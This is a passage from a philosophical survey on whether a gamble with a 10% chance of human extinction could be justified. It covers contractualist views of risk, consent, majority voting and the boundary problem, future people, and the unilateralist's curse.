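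Rüger presses the same point with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of extra-heavy glass, disfiguring the people inside and reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Someone who can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box should save her, even though the other 25 will be disfigured. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see how making the boxes opaque could make that right.

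Sune Holm defends the ex post view against Frick's argument from the single child. Frick finds it odd that a child who took a risky vaccine alone and died would have no complaint, while an equally unlucky child among a million would have one. Holm replies that the lone child lacks a full complaint only if we already discount harms by their probability, which is the point in dispute. He also thinks it matters morally that, with a million children, somebody is certain to die. He warns that Frick's view may permit much riskier policies than societies now allow, since it requires only that each person's expected utility be good enough.

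Scanlon originally worried about rules that improve everyone's prospects by sacrificing a few people later. Suppose a government adopts a rule that it will pick a tiny minority at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably benefit from the research without being picked. Frick answers that the authorities must be able to justify every stage of such a scheme to each person at the time, and that they can't justify the experiment to someone who has been picked, however small her chance of being picked was when the rule was adopted.

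### Deciding as if the outcome were known

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the ex ante Pareto principle in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. In their main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has two medicines and must give both children the same one. The equal medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment and a utility of 0.8. The risky medicine leaves one child with perfect sight and a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment and a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get either result, so the risky medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825, and the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

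The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one. She would choose the equal medicine, because sparing Bill a fall from 0.8 to 0.65 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1.
2. Suppose she knew that Bill would be the lucky one. She would choose the equal medicine again, this time for Adam's sake.
3. One of these must be true, so Teresa already knows what she would choose if she had full information.
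4. It is irrational to choose against a preference that she knows she would have with full information. She should therefore give the equal medicine, although the risky one offers each child better prospects.

Teresa could reply that a guardian acting only for Adam would have agreed to the risky medicine, and so would a guardian acting only for Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians would agree only because they don't know what will happen. If both were fully informed, one would object, and Teresa knows this even though she doesn't know which one.

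The argument depends heavily on its first step. A utilitarian would choose the risky medicine even if she knew who would lose, because the children's utilities add up to 1.65 rather than 1.6. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that an equal chance of perfect sight may make the resulting inequality less unfair, possibly by enough to justify the risky medicine.

In 2009 the United States Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, judging that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped some women who would otherwise die early of undetected cancer, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials should give extra weight to those women's interests.

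### When everyone shares one fate

None of this counts against the 90/10 project. Teresa would go ahead if she knew that the project would succeed and stop if she knew that it would kill everyone, so she can't work out what she would do with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

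Several other objections to risky policies also fail against the 90/10 project. One concerns hidden victims, such as the hostage behind the ordinary glass, whose chance of death is 1 in 26 if one thinks of her as "Zeta" but 100% if one thinks of her as "the person in the ordinary box". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined, and favours a strict reading, which in effect requires a policy to improve people's prospects however one picks them out. The project has no hidden victim, because it exposes a person to the same 10% risk whether one calls her Zeta or the oldest woman in Peru.

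Ex ante contractualists also have trouble explaining why the victims of a permissible risk should receive compensation, according to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025). This problem makes no practical difference after an extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. Unlike the medical experiments, the project also has no stage at which a few people suffer for the rest. But Frick's demand that every stage be justifiable still matters. If warning signs appeared halfway through and raised the estimated risk to 50%, the builders would need a new justification for continuing.

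On the ex post view, the strongest objection to a pollutant that endangers people independently is an objection to certain death, because the pollutant is certain to kill somebody. The 90/10 project has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Moreau suggests discounting an objection by the probability of the harm when nobody knows whether anyone will be harmed, and Rüger thinks that ex post contractualists should consider how likely the deaths are and not treat the expected number as a certainty. On their approach, the objection to the project is only a tenth as strong as the objection to the pollutant, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

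Other contractualists would resist this. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, discusses the principle that two risks deserve the same treatment if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses are spread across possible outcomes. Under that principle, the pollutant and the project would deserve the same treatment. Zameska rejects the principle, but his reason doesn't distinguish the pollutant from the project. He contrasts firing a revolver with one loaded chamber at a person with destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Only the person facing the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification. The pollutant and the project both endanger people who certainly exist, and on the version of ex post contractualism that Zameska works with, neither objection is weaker because the harm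 is improbable. But then people would have as strong an objection to a one in a billion chance of extinction as to a one in ten chance.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people may object, after the event, both to any harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. If the 90/10 project succeeds, each dissenter can still complain that the builders put her life at risk. Her complaint is weaker than one about being killed, but it explains how the builders could wrong her without harming her.

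### Equality and common disaster

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a concern for equality can lead us to object less to a danger because it would kill everybody, though this may seem perverse. Suppose a society has only two members, and compare four hazards that each cause one death on average.

| Hazard | Risk to each person | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
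| One named person dies | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each person has a separate coin toss | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides for both | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who wants to share risks equally will prefer separate coin tosses to the certain death of a named person. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) be the values she places on no deaths, one death and two deaths. Her preference means that

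¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1).

Subtracting ½*u*(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½*u*(0) + ½*u*(2) > *u*(1).

The left-hand side is now the value of a single toss that kills both people or neither. If she judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, she must prefer that toss to one certain death. She must also prefer it to the separate tosses, whose value lies halfway between the two. Keeney calls this preference risk prone, and he proved that any measure based only on the number of deaths must be risk prone if it favours an equal balance of risks. He also showed that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

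A concern for equal outcomes leads to the same preference more directly. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, one always ends up far worse off than the other, whereas they always end up equal if the toss decides whether both live or both die. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later distinguished fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who eventually dies. The 90/10 project is perfectly fair in both senses, since it gives everyone the same risk and the same fate. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, worked out which of six fairness conditions are compatible with one another in a society of two.

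Ordinary opinion seems to favor the opposite view. A survey reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of *N* with independent risks of 1/*N* to each person. In a large population, the independent risks would kill nobody about 37% of the time, one person about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. The results suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe, and so would accept one certain death to avoid the chance of several.

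Keeney's result shows that equality is a poor guide to gambles of this kind, not that extinction is fairer than a disaster with survivors. An outcome that kills all 8 billion people leaves no inequality to object to.

### The size of the loss

The most obvious objection to the project is the number of deaths, but contractualists have difficulty stating it. Each of the 8 billion people can object to her own death, but she can't add the others' deaths to her objection. She can still object to what she would personally lose if the others died too. If she died alone, her children would outlive her and other people could finish her work. Extinction would prevent both, so she has a stronger objection to it than to an ordinary death.

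Suppose life as it is now is worth 10 to each person and death is worth 0. The project then improves everyone's prospects only if the good outcome is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1, to each of them. If it is, the ex ante Pareto principle favours going ahead. But people differ in how much they have to gain, most obviously the old and the young, so the principle will rarely settle the matter.

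When interests conflict, ex ante contractualists compare people's objections one at a time. Suppose a contented woman would gain nothing from the good outcome, and the project lowers her expected well-being from 10 to 9. Her objection to it has a strength of 1. A dying man whom only the project can cure would go from almost 0 to at least 9, so his objection to blocking it is about nine times as strong. If only these figures mattered, the builders could go ahead for this one man's sake, even if every healthy person on Earth refused.

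Frick faces the same difficulty in a smaller case. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and he concedes that at some point Jones should be left to die. To reach that conclusion, he adds a concern for people's well-being in general that is not part of contractualism. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and points out that ex post contractualists could defend their own theory in the same way. Even if it is ad hoc, some such addition seems necessary here, because otherwise one man's claim would outweigh 800 million expected deaths.

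Contractualists have two other replies. Scanlon lets people object on grounds other than well-being, including a lack of control over their own bodies. That might make endangering the contented woman harder to justify than failing to rescue the dying man, as many rights theorists believe it is. Contractualists also judge general principles rather than single acts. A principle that allowed one laboratory to take a 10% risk of extinction would allow others to do the same whenever they could offer enough new benefits. Humanity's chance of surviving seven such gambles would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. The contented woman, and perhaps the dying man too, could reasonably reject that principle.

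### Actual agreement

Contractualists don't strictly need anyone to vote for a gamble that is justifiable to each person. People can reject a principle unreasonably, or welcome one that wrongs them. But a vote can still help. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, considers the claim that someone who chooses for others should defer to their attitudes to risk if she knows them, and otherwise be cautious. A vote could reveal some of those attitudes. It would also weaken the complaints of those who voted yes, since they could hardly object afterwards to a danger they had understood and chosen.

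Some people have unusual reasons to refuse. Suppose one child in the vaccination case already has a paralysed leg, and the paralysing vaccine would affect only that leg. That vaccine would do her no further harm, whereas the risky vaccine would give her a 0.1% chance of death. Her guardian would be right to refuse the risky vaccine on her behalf, and the ex ante Pareto principle no longer applies, because the risky vaccine makes one child's prospects worse. Under Frick's method, the risky vaccine is still the better choice, since other children have a much stronger objection to losing the use of a leg. Giving her the risky vaccine would therefore be justifiable to her, even though it is against her interests and she has good reason to vote against it.

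Scanlon considers only what he calls generic reasons, which anyone in a certain position would have, and leaves out idiosyncratic interests. The child's reason qualifies, because anyone with her condition would share it. The case of a man who opposes the 90/10 project because his religion forbids people to seek an escape from death is less clear. A contractualist would probably describe him more generally, as someone who gains little and faces a 10% chance of death, and give his objection the weight that anyone's would have in that position. This protects the others from arbitrary vetoes, but it protects the man less than a requirement to get his consent would. A doctor who needs a patient's consent for a blood transfusion must respect her refusal even if hardly anyone else accepts her reason.

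A majority vote doesn't make the gamble justifiable to each person if it wasn't already. The contented woman still has her objection, and 4.8 billion votes don't add up to a stronger reason against her. Unanimous, well-informed agreement would be different, just as eight people may agree to go on a dangerous expedition that it would be wrong to force on any of them.

Mongin (2017) calls even unanimous agreement spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it, and denies that such agreement has any moral standing. Suppose Clara and Ben both support the project. Clara values the good outcome at 10.5 and thinks the risk of extinction is 1%. Ben values it at 15 and thinks the risk is 30%. Each expects to do better than the 10 they would have without the project, so both vote yes. If the risk is really 10%, Clara's prospects with the project are worth 9.45, and she has voted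 against her own interests.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also doubt that Teresa must defer to Adam and Bill if they are adults who want the risky medicine. One reason is that the men's wishes rest on incomplete information. The other is that respect for autonomy requires deference only about choices that a person has a right to make, and the choice of medicine is Teresa's because the medicine belongs to her. This second reason doesn't apply to the builders of the 90/10 project, who would be risking other people's lives.

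### Imagined agreement

Instead of holding a vote, the builders might appeal to hypothetical consent, which lacks the main power of actual consent, by claiming that everyone would agree to the project if they thought about it clearly. If a man would have lent his neighbour his car but she never asked, she may not take it. His willingness may make the taking less serious, but he never gave up his right to say no.

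What hypothetical consent shows also depends on the conditions under which we imagine people agreeing. If we imagine them as they are, with their present fears and beliefs, hypothetical consent is only a prediction of how they would vote, and the prediction is false once 3.2 billion people have actually voted no. If we instead imagine perfectly reasonable people who accept whatever they have good reason to accept, they would agree to the project if it is justifiable to each of them. But then their agreement follows from the justification and can't supply it.

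Intermediate versions correct some mistakes but leave people's values unchanged. These are more informative, because a vote based on a false report may not show what the voter wants. But correcting mistakes can change votes in either direction. It would turn Clara against the project, and it might win over somebody who had overestimated the risk. If the builders decide on their own which mistakes to correct, they can get almost any answer they like. Full information also can't include the outcome of the gamble, because then everyone with something to gain would agree to a project that was going to succeed, and nobody would agree to one that was going to fail.

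## Majority votes and who is entitled to one

Neither individual consent nor contractualism gives a majority any power over the people it outvotes. In ordinary politics, though, losing a vote doesn't release anyone from the result. A woman who voted against a lower speed limit still has to keep to it. According to Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, this is because she faces a penalty if she disobeys and because laws made by a legitimate authority have moral force. If votes always had that force, the 3.2 billion people who voted against the 90/10 project would have to put up with it.

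### Why losers accept a vote

Many philosophers explain this moral force by equality. Citizens disagree but need a single decision, and anyone who overrides a fair vote treats his own judgement as worth more than other people's. Thomas Christiano built a theory of democratic authority on this idea in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Halstead (2016), in *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, explains that these philosophers believe in an equal right to influence political decisions, however each person uses it. Taking the vote away from women would be unjust even if the men who kept it looked after women's interests perfectly.

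The argument suits the 90/10 project better than it suits surgery. Each patient can decide for herself, but the project goes ahead for everybody or nobody, so the world has to settle on one answer. If the dissenters had a veto, the judgement of 3.2 billion people would prevail over that of 4.8 billion whose lives are also at stake.

Other philosophers, called instrumentalists, defend voting only insofar as it leads to good decisions. Halstead lists Joseph Raz, Ronald Dworkin and Richard Arneson among them. Voting may lead to good decisions because people know their own interests better than officials do, or because large groups judge better than small ones, which would make a majority vote evidence that a decision is good. An instrumentalist has little reason to defer to a vote on the 90/10 project until someone shows that voters judge such gambles well.

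Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should choose the values that artificial intelligence systems follow, and part of their answer also applies to imposing large risks. Nobody has proved that a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking, and reasonable people disagree about such questions. A proof would justify the project, and a vote would then add little. Without one, supporters of democracy hope to justify the decision politically, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this may fail, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation. When nobody knows whether an act is permissible, and life will go on much as before without it, people also have the simpler option of not doing it.

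### What majorities may not do

Hardly anyone thinks that a majority may do whatever it likes. Goodin says that a democracy cannot consistently endorse torture or genocide, however many people vote for it. He thinks this limit comes from democracy itself, because any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to put genocide on the ballot. Christiano accepts that undemocratic institutions, such as courts, may protect liberal rights and an economic minimum. John Rawls held that majorities have no right to leave people's basic needs unmet.

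A defender of the 90/10 project can say that these limits exist to stop a majority from sacrificing other people. In a typical case of majority tyranny, the majority spares itself, but here 4.8 billion people have voted to risk their own lives and their children's. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but the same danger can burden some people more than others. A law against prayer applies to everyone but burdens only believers. Similarly, a contented woman has far more to lose from the project than a dying man, although both face the same 10% risk.

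Democracies sometimes force citizens into mortal danger, most plainly by conscripting them. They usually defend conscription by pointing to an enemy who will kill or enslave people if nobody fights. The 90/10 project has no such defence, so conscription is only a weak precedent for it.

Another common limit is the supermajority. Goodin considers it more democratic than a simple majority for "big decisions" such as amending a constitution, and for protecting a permanent minority. Under a two-thirds rule, the 90/10 project would need 5.33 billion votes and would fall about 530 million short. The rule makes sense if wrongly approving a project is worse than wrongly rejecting it, as it plainly is here. But if 6 billion people voted yes, the project would pass with 2 billion still opposed, and nothing in the rule justifies counting their claims for less than those of 3.2 billion. The rule also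 favours whatever happens when a vote fails, which would be a serious fault if the proposal were to deflect an asteroid.

A majority must also leave later voters free to change course because, according to Goodin, they are equally entitled to make their own laws. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, which is that respect for a person's choices is no reason to respect a choice to give up all future choice. Opponents of a speed limit can campaign to repeal it, but nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction. If voters rejected the project, they could still approve a safer version ten years later, though some people would die of curable diseases in the meantime.

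Of the usual limits on majorities, the 90/10 project most clearly breaks the one against binding a later electorate. A child who is eight now would be able to vote in ten years, but the project might kill her before then. The objection that extinction leaves no later electorate to bind may hold for people not yet born, but it doesn't hold for children who are already alive.

### Overriding a vote when the stakes are high

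Halstead argues that nearly all democratic theorists already allow undemocratic means of preventing very bad outcomes. He calls the principle High Stakes Instrumentalism. Under it, if some procedures for making a decision would lead to a severe injustice and others would not, a country should use one that avoids the injustice, whether or not it is democratic. Judicial review is a familiar example, since a few unelected judges can stop a majority from suppressing a religion.

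Theorists who believe in an equal right to political influence can accept this principle in two ways. They may think that preventing a severe injustice outweighs the right, in which case overriding the vote is justified but regrettable. Or they may think that nobody has a democratic right to cause severe injustice, so there is nothing to regret.

Most of these theorists, Halstead thinks, imagine that such cases are rare, and he argues that they are common:

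- In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a minimum sentence of three years, although he calculates that it is about as dangerous as selling twenty scuba-diving lessons.
- Most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003.
- Every modern democracy permits factory farming, which makes billions of animals suffer each year.

He names the failure to deal with existential risks as another likely example. He doesn't defend the principle, although he thinks it is hard to reject, and he is unsure whether undemocratic procedures would do better.

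To block the 90/10 project under this principle after 60% of voters had approved it, a court would have to hold that exposing 3.2 billion unwilling people to a one in ten chance of death is a severe injustice even if they all survive. This is because Halstead words the principle in terms of procedures that would actually produce a severe injustice. If the injustice is everybody's death, there is a 90% chance that the vote won't produce it, and the court can't know beforehand. Many rights theorists would agree that imposing the risk is itself a severe injustice, and one of Halstead's own examples supports this view. He calls the failure to cut greenhouse gas emissions severely unjust, and thinks that perhaps its most important downside is the risk of warming above 6 °C, which could be catastrophic. He puts that risk at more than 1%. Anyone who accepts that such a risk can make a policy severely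 unjust should let the court block a project with a 10% risk of extinction.

Suppose that 60% vote no and the laboratory wants to go ahead anyway. Its directors might say that the voters have condemned millions of sick people to death, and that only an undemocratic decision can save them. Replying that the voters merely let people die isn't enough, because Halstead counts some failures to help as severe injustices, including how little rich countries spend on foreign aid and medical research.

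But the principle recommends procedures that avoid severe injustice, and the directors would replace a failure to cure the sick with a 10% chance of killing everyone, including the sick. The principle also does not favour undemocratic means when a democratic procedure would avoid the injustice too. The directors could publish their evidence and ask for another vote, or the voters could pay for slower research into the same diseases.

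The directors would have a better case if the world faced a 20% risk of extinction without the project and 10% with it. A no vote would then leave everyone in greater danger, and the principle that allows a court to block a reckless project could allow somebody to carry out a protective one. What the principle permits depends on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous, so it isn't biased towards caution.

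In practice, it matters a lot who makes that comparison. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments use fear to justify emergency powers and then keep them. For example, the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let its president launch nuclear weapons on his own authority. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for each disaster's size and severity. This correlation is weak evidence, because badly run governments may declare more emergencies and also let more people die. Even so, if a laboratory may override a vote whenever its directors judge that waiting is more dangerous, the vote will restrain only the laboratories that already agree with it.

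### Drawing the electorate

The 90/10 ballot has so far included everyone alive, but binding votes take place within countries. A bare majority of the roughly 340 million people in the United States is about 2% of humanity.

| Who votes | Votes needed to win | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people in a country of 340 million | 85 million | 1% |
| Everyone in a country of 340 million | 170 million | 2% |
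| All adults in the world, about 5.6 billion | 2.8 billion | 35% |
| All 8 billion people | 4 billion | 50% |
| All 8 billion people, with a two-thirds rule | 5.33 billion | 67% |

A national vote could be perfectly fair among a country's citizens and still let 2% of humanity risk the lives of the other 98%. Political theorists call the question of who should have a vote the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Some theorists think democratic principles can't settle it, because a group has to exist before it can vote on anything. Goodin rejects this view because it implies that a community in which one person in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one in which every adult can.

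The most popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Without a say, they are likely to live at the mercy of forces they can't control.

Goodin gave the principle its broadest form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Letting the actual result determine who may vote would be circular, since the result depends on who votes. If Americans rejected the 90/10 project, it would not affect Peruvians, who would then seem to have had no claim to a vote. If Americans approved it, the Peruvians should have been included. Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.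 This leads to a single global democracy in which everyone may vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is. He thinks including people with nothing at stake would do no harm, because they would vote at random.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's version of the principle is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose. This is a serious problem for most decisions, since few people think Peruvians should vote on bus lanes in Oslo. It doesn't matter for the 90/10 project, which could kill every living person, so even a narrow version of the principle would give everyone alive a vote.

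The same article points out that a principle based on interests need not give everybody an equal vote. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks each person's influence should depend on her stake, and suggests measuring it by the difference between the best and worst outcomes for her. The contented woman, who would lose a life worth 10 if the project failed and gain nothing if it succeeded, has a stake of 10. The dying man has the same stake if the project would restore him to a life worth 10. They would therefore get equal votes, although ex ante contractualists would treat his claim as nine times as strong as her objection. Stakes would differ more between the young and the old. A young woman with sixty years ahead of her might have several times the vote of a man of ninety.

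A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people whom a law governs or coerces. It explains why a long-term resident who must pay taxes and obey the police seems to have a claim to vote, while a foreigner who merely loses trade does not. But it has the strange result that banning a project that endangers humanity would require a worldwide vote, while permitting it would not. If the United States permits the 90/10 project, its law does not govern or coerce anyone in Peru, so Peruvians have no vote on it. If a treaty bans the project everywhere, it governs everyone, so everyone has a claim to vote on the ban.

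Supporters of the all-subjected principle could answer that exposing people to a risk of death they cannot escape is at least as bad as coercing them. That seems right, but their principle would then include everyone alive in this case, just as the all-affected principle does.

*Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders, much as each individual is free to run her own life so long as she doesn't injure others. With that protection, foreigners might not need a vote. Peruvians don't need one on American road rules, or on a project that the United States has no right to carry out. This is simpler than a world election and protects people whose governments would never let them vote freely. But it can't settle whether humanity as a whole may take the gamble, because no living person is outside a world electorate.

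A world decision could also give each state one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would then count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan would have at least 140,000 times the influence of each Indian. China and India together hold about 35% of humanity but have only 1% of the votes in the Assembly. Governments may also vote without consulting their citizens. Equal votes for states make some sense in trade or territorial disputes, where a small country needs protection from its neighbours. But extinction threatens individual people, and a state has no life to lose apart from theirs. State votes would work better as an additional requirement. Switzerland amends its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree, and a similar rule would stop a few populous countries from approving the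 gamble when most other countries oppose it.

Halstead discusses Jason Brennan's argument that incompetent voters should lose the vote because so many government decisions are important. On the 90/10 ballot, that might mean only people who understand what a 10% risk is could vote. Anyone who accepts High Stakes Instrumentalism can reject this proposal only by showing that it wouldn't improve decisions. But a better-informed electorate would still be risking the lives of the people it had excluded without asking them or getting their consent.

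### Children and animals

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. If all the adults voted and 60% of them approved the project, the 3.4 billion yes votes would come from only 42% of humanity. Goodin observes that real democracies assume parents will keep their children's interests in mind when they vote. Philippe Van Parijs has discussed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more impartial.

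Parents know their children and usually want them to flourish, so this arrangement works fairly well for schools and pensions. It is less convincing as permission to risk the children's lives. A father may consent to a dangerous operation that his daughter needs, but few people would let him expose a healthy daughter to a one in ten chance of death to get richer.

Animals have interests too, but giving them proxies could have odd results. A proxy for farmed pigs might conclude that human extinction would be good for the pigs because it would end factory farming. It seems more sensible to treat animal suffering as a limit on what voters may decide, as Halstead does when he calls factory farming a severe injustice however popular it is. *Defining the demos* argues for excluding animals from the electorate on the more general ground that voting is a way for people to act together, so only beings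 capable of such agency can take part.

### People who may never exist

Goodin thinks that future people belong in the electorate, since present decisions will certainly affect them, and that they are left out only because we have no way to consult them. Tännsjö denies that we affect them, if "affecting" someone means making her better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. Any large political decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. If the 90/10 project succeeds, the people of the year 2300 will owe their existence to it and, provided their lives are worth living, will have little reason to complain. If it fails, there will be no people in 2300. The all-affected principle therefore gives future people no vote in either case.

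Tännsjö applies this reasoning even to nuclear waste that lowers the quality of life of people centuries from now. Most readers will think that the waste affects those people, and may take this as a reason to doubt his definition. He still believes that disposing of the waste in this way would be wrong, even though it wrongs nobody in particular. He concludes that decisions about the distant future call for a democracy that looks for the right answer, not one that adds up its members' interests.

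A similar dispute divides contractualists. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological traumas. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, she and Frick hold that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence, so people who never exist can't complain of not being created. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this, and think contractualism leaves room for such claims.

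In her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns argues that Scanlon's theory can include future people, and that it avoids the problem that our decisions determine who will exist. People who are going to exist can therefore object to a principle, whoever they turn out to be. An uncomfortable consequence is that future generations could object to a project that left the planet poisoned, but not to one that prevented them from existing. This makes little practical difference for the 90/10 project, because 8 billion living people can object to being killed. It would matter much more if the danger were a drug that painlessly made everyone infertile.

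Anyone who thinks that future people do have standing needs a way to represent them. Some theorists have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Courts already appoint guardians for heirs too young to act for themselves. Without such representatives, present voters can pass burdens on to future people, who can't vote to stop them. Tännsjö objects that the representatives wouldn't be accountable, because future people could never dismiss them.

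Goodin doubts that personal guardians could work far into the future. If everyone has two children, a woman will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, which is the number for the eighth generation.) She can't know what they will want, and each of them will have 1,023 other ancestors with an equal duty to care. He would rather have laws that state what present voters owe to the future and a commissioner who complains when governments break those laws. Voters could abolish the commissioner, but he thinks that would be undemocratic.

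There is also no obvious number of votes to give a proxy. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, as one estimate has it, giving the proxy one vote for each would outnumber the votes of the living by 1.25 million to one. A proxy might also accept large risks. Suppose the project has a 10% risk of causing extinction, but would multiply the number of future people by *k* if it succeeds. It raises the expected number of future people whenever 0.9*k* is greater than 1, which means *k* is greater than about 1.11. A proxy who cared only about that expected number would therefore accept the 10% risk in return for a future population 12% larger. Goodin's laws would be safer, since they could forbid such a gamble.

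### Democratising risk and its critics

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp apply democratic principles to the study of human extinction. They object that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars, largely funded by billionaires, has defined which futures count as disasters and has advised governments on that basis. Under the group's influential definition, a future in which humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They argue that it is dangerous to rely on one unpopular view when nobody knows which moral theory is correct, though they don't claim that such a view must be false.

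They give three reasons for making decisions about extinction democratically. First, avoiding extinction is a project for the whole species, so nobody should exclude people's values without a compelling argument. Second, they expect diverse groups to judge better than narrow ones. Third, they regard voters as a fail-safe, because people are unlikely to tolerate a risk that could kill them. They want ordinary citizens to deliberate before voting, and draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore's account of what makes a procedure democratic.

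Halstead's examples count against the fail-safe. Cremer and Kemp say that democracies make war less likely, but American voters supported the invasion of Iraq, and most of that war's victims were foreigners. The fail-safe should work better when voters are risking their own lives, as they would be on the 90/10 ballot. Even then, it depends on voters believing in the danger, since a voter who thinks the risk is zero has no selfish reason to refuse.

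Other critics say Cremer and Kemp put too much faith in majority opinion, which has often been badly wrong. Most people once accepted slavery and the subordination of women, and reformers such as Bentham and Mill were right to disagree. A citizens' assembly might also cut spending on dangers its members found strange. Some independent bodies, such as central banks, seem to do better without direct democratic control. Defenders of the paper reply that it never proposed replacing experts, who could still advise an assembly before it decided.

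The critics are right that being in the minority is weak evidence of being wrong. Their argument is a good reason to let minorities publish, campaign and spend their own money on preventing disasters. Cremer and Kemp may ask too much when they want even recommendations for reducing risk to wait for an assembly's approval, at least if the recommended measure is harmless and the danger is near.

The fact that majorities were wrong about slavery doesn't entitle a minority to gamble with everyone's lives. The abolitionists wanted to stop people from treating others as property, and they didn't have to endanger the rest of humanity to do it. The builders of the 90/10 project would be risking 8 billion lives on their own opinion, and past errors by majorities are no reason to think the builders are less likely to be mistaken. Those errors wouldn't help the builders' case if they won a vote either,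 since a majority can also be wrong about a 10% chance of extinction.

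## What agreement shows about whether a gamble is wise

Both builders and voters can misjudge a gamble. How often a bad one goes ahead depends partly on whether a single builder, most people or everyone must judge it wise, and partly on whether people's mistakes are independent. If they are, agreement can be strong evidence that a gamble is wise.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if all twenty governments are unbiased and want what is best for the world. The more governments can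 act, the more likely it is that one overrates the plan badly enough to try it.

The idea comes from auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and has therefore probably paid too much. That bidder loses only her own money, but a similar mistake can harm other people. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him but hadn't. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

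Suppose eleven laboratories could each carry out a project like the 90/10 one. Nobody knows the exact odds or how good the good outcome would be, so each laboratory estimates the project's overall value. Leaving things as they are has a value of zero, and the project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good on average. Each laboratory's estimate is −1 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory favours the project if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has about a 16% chance of happening.

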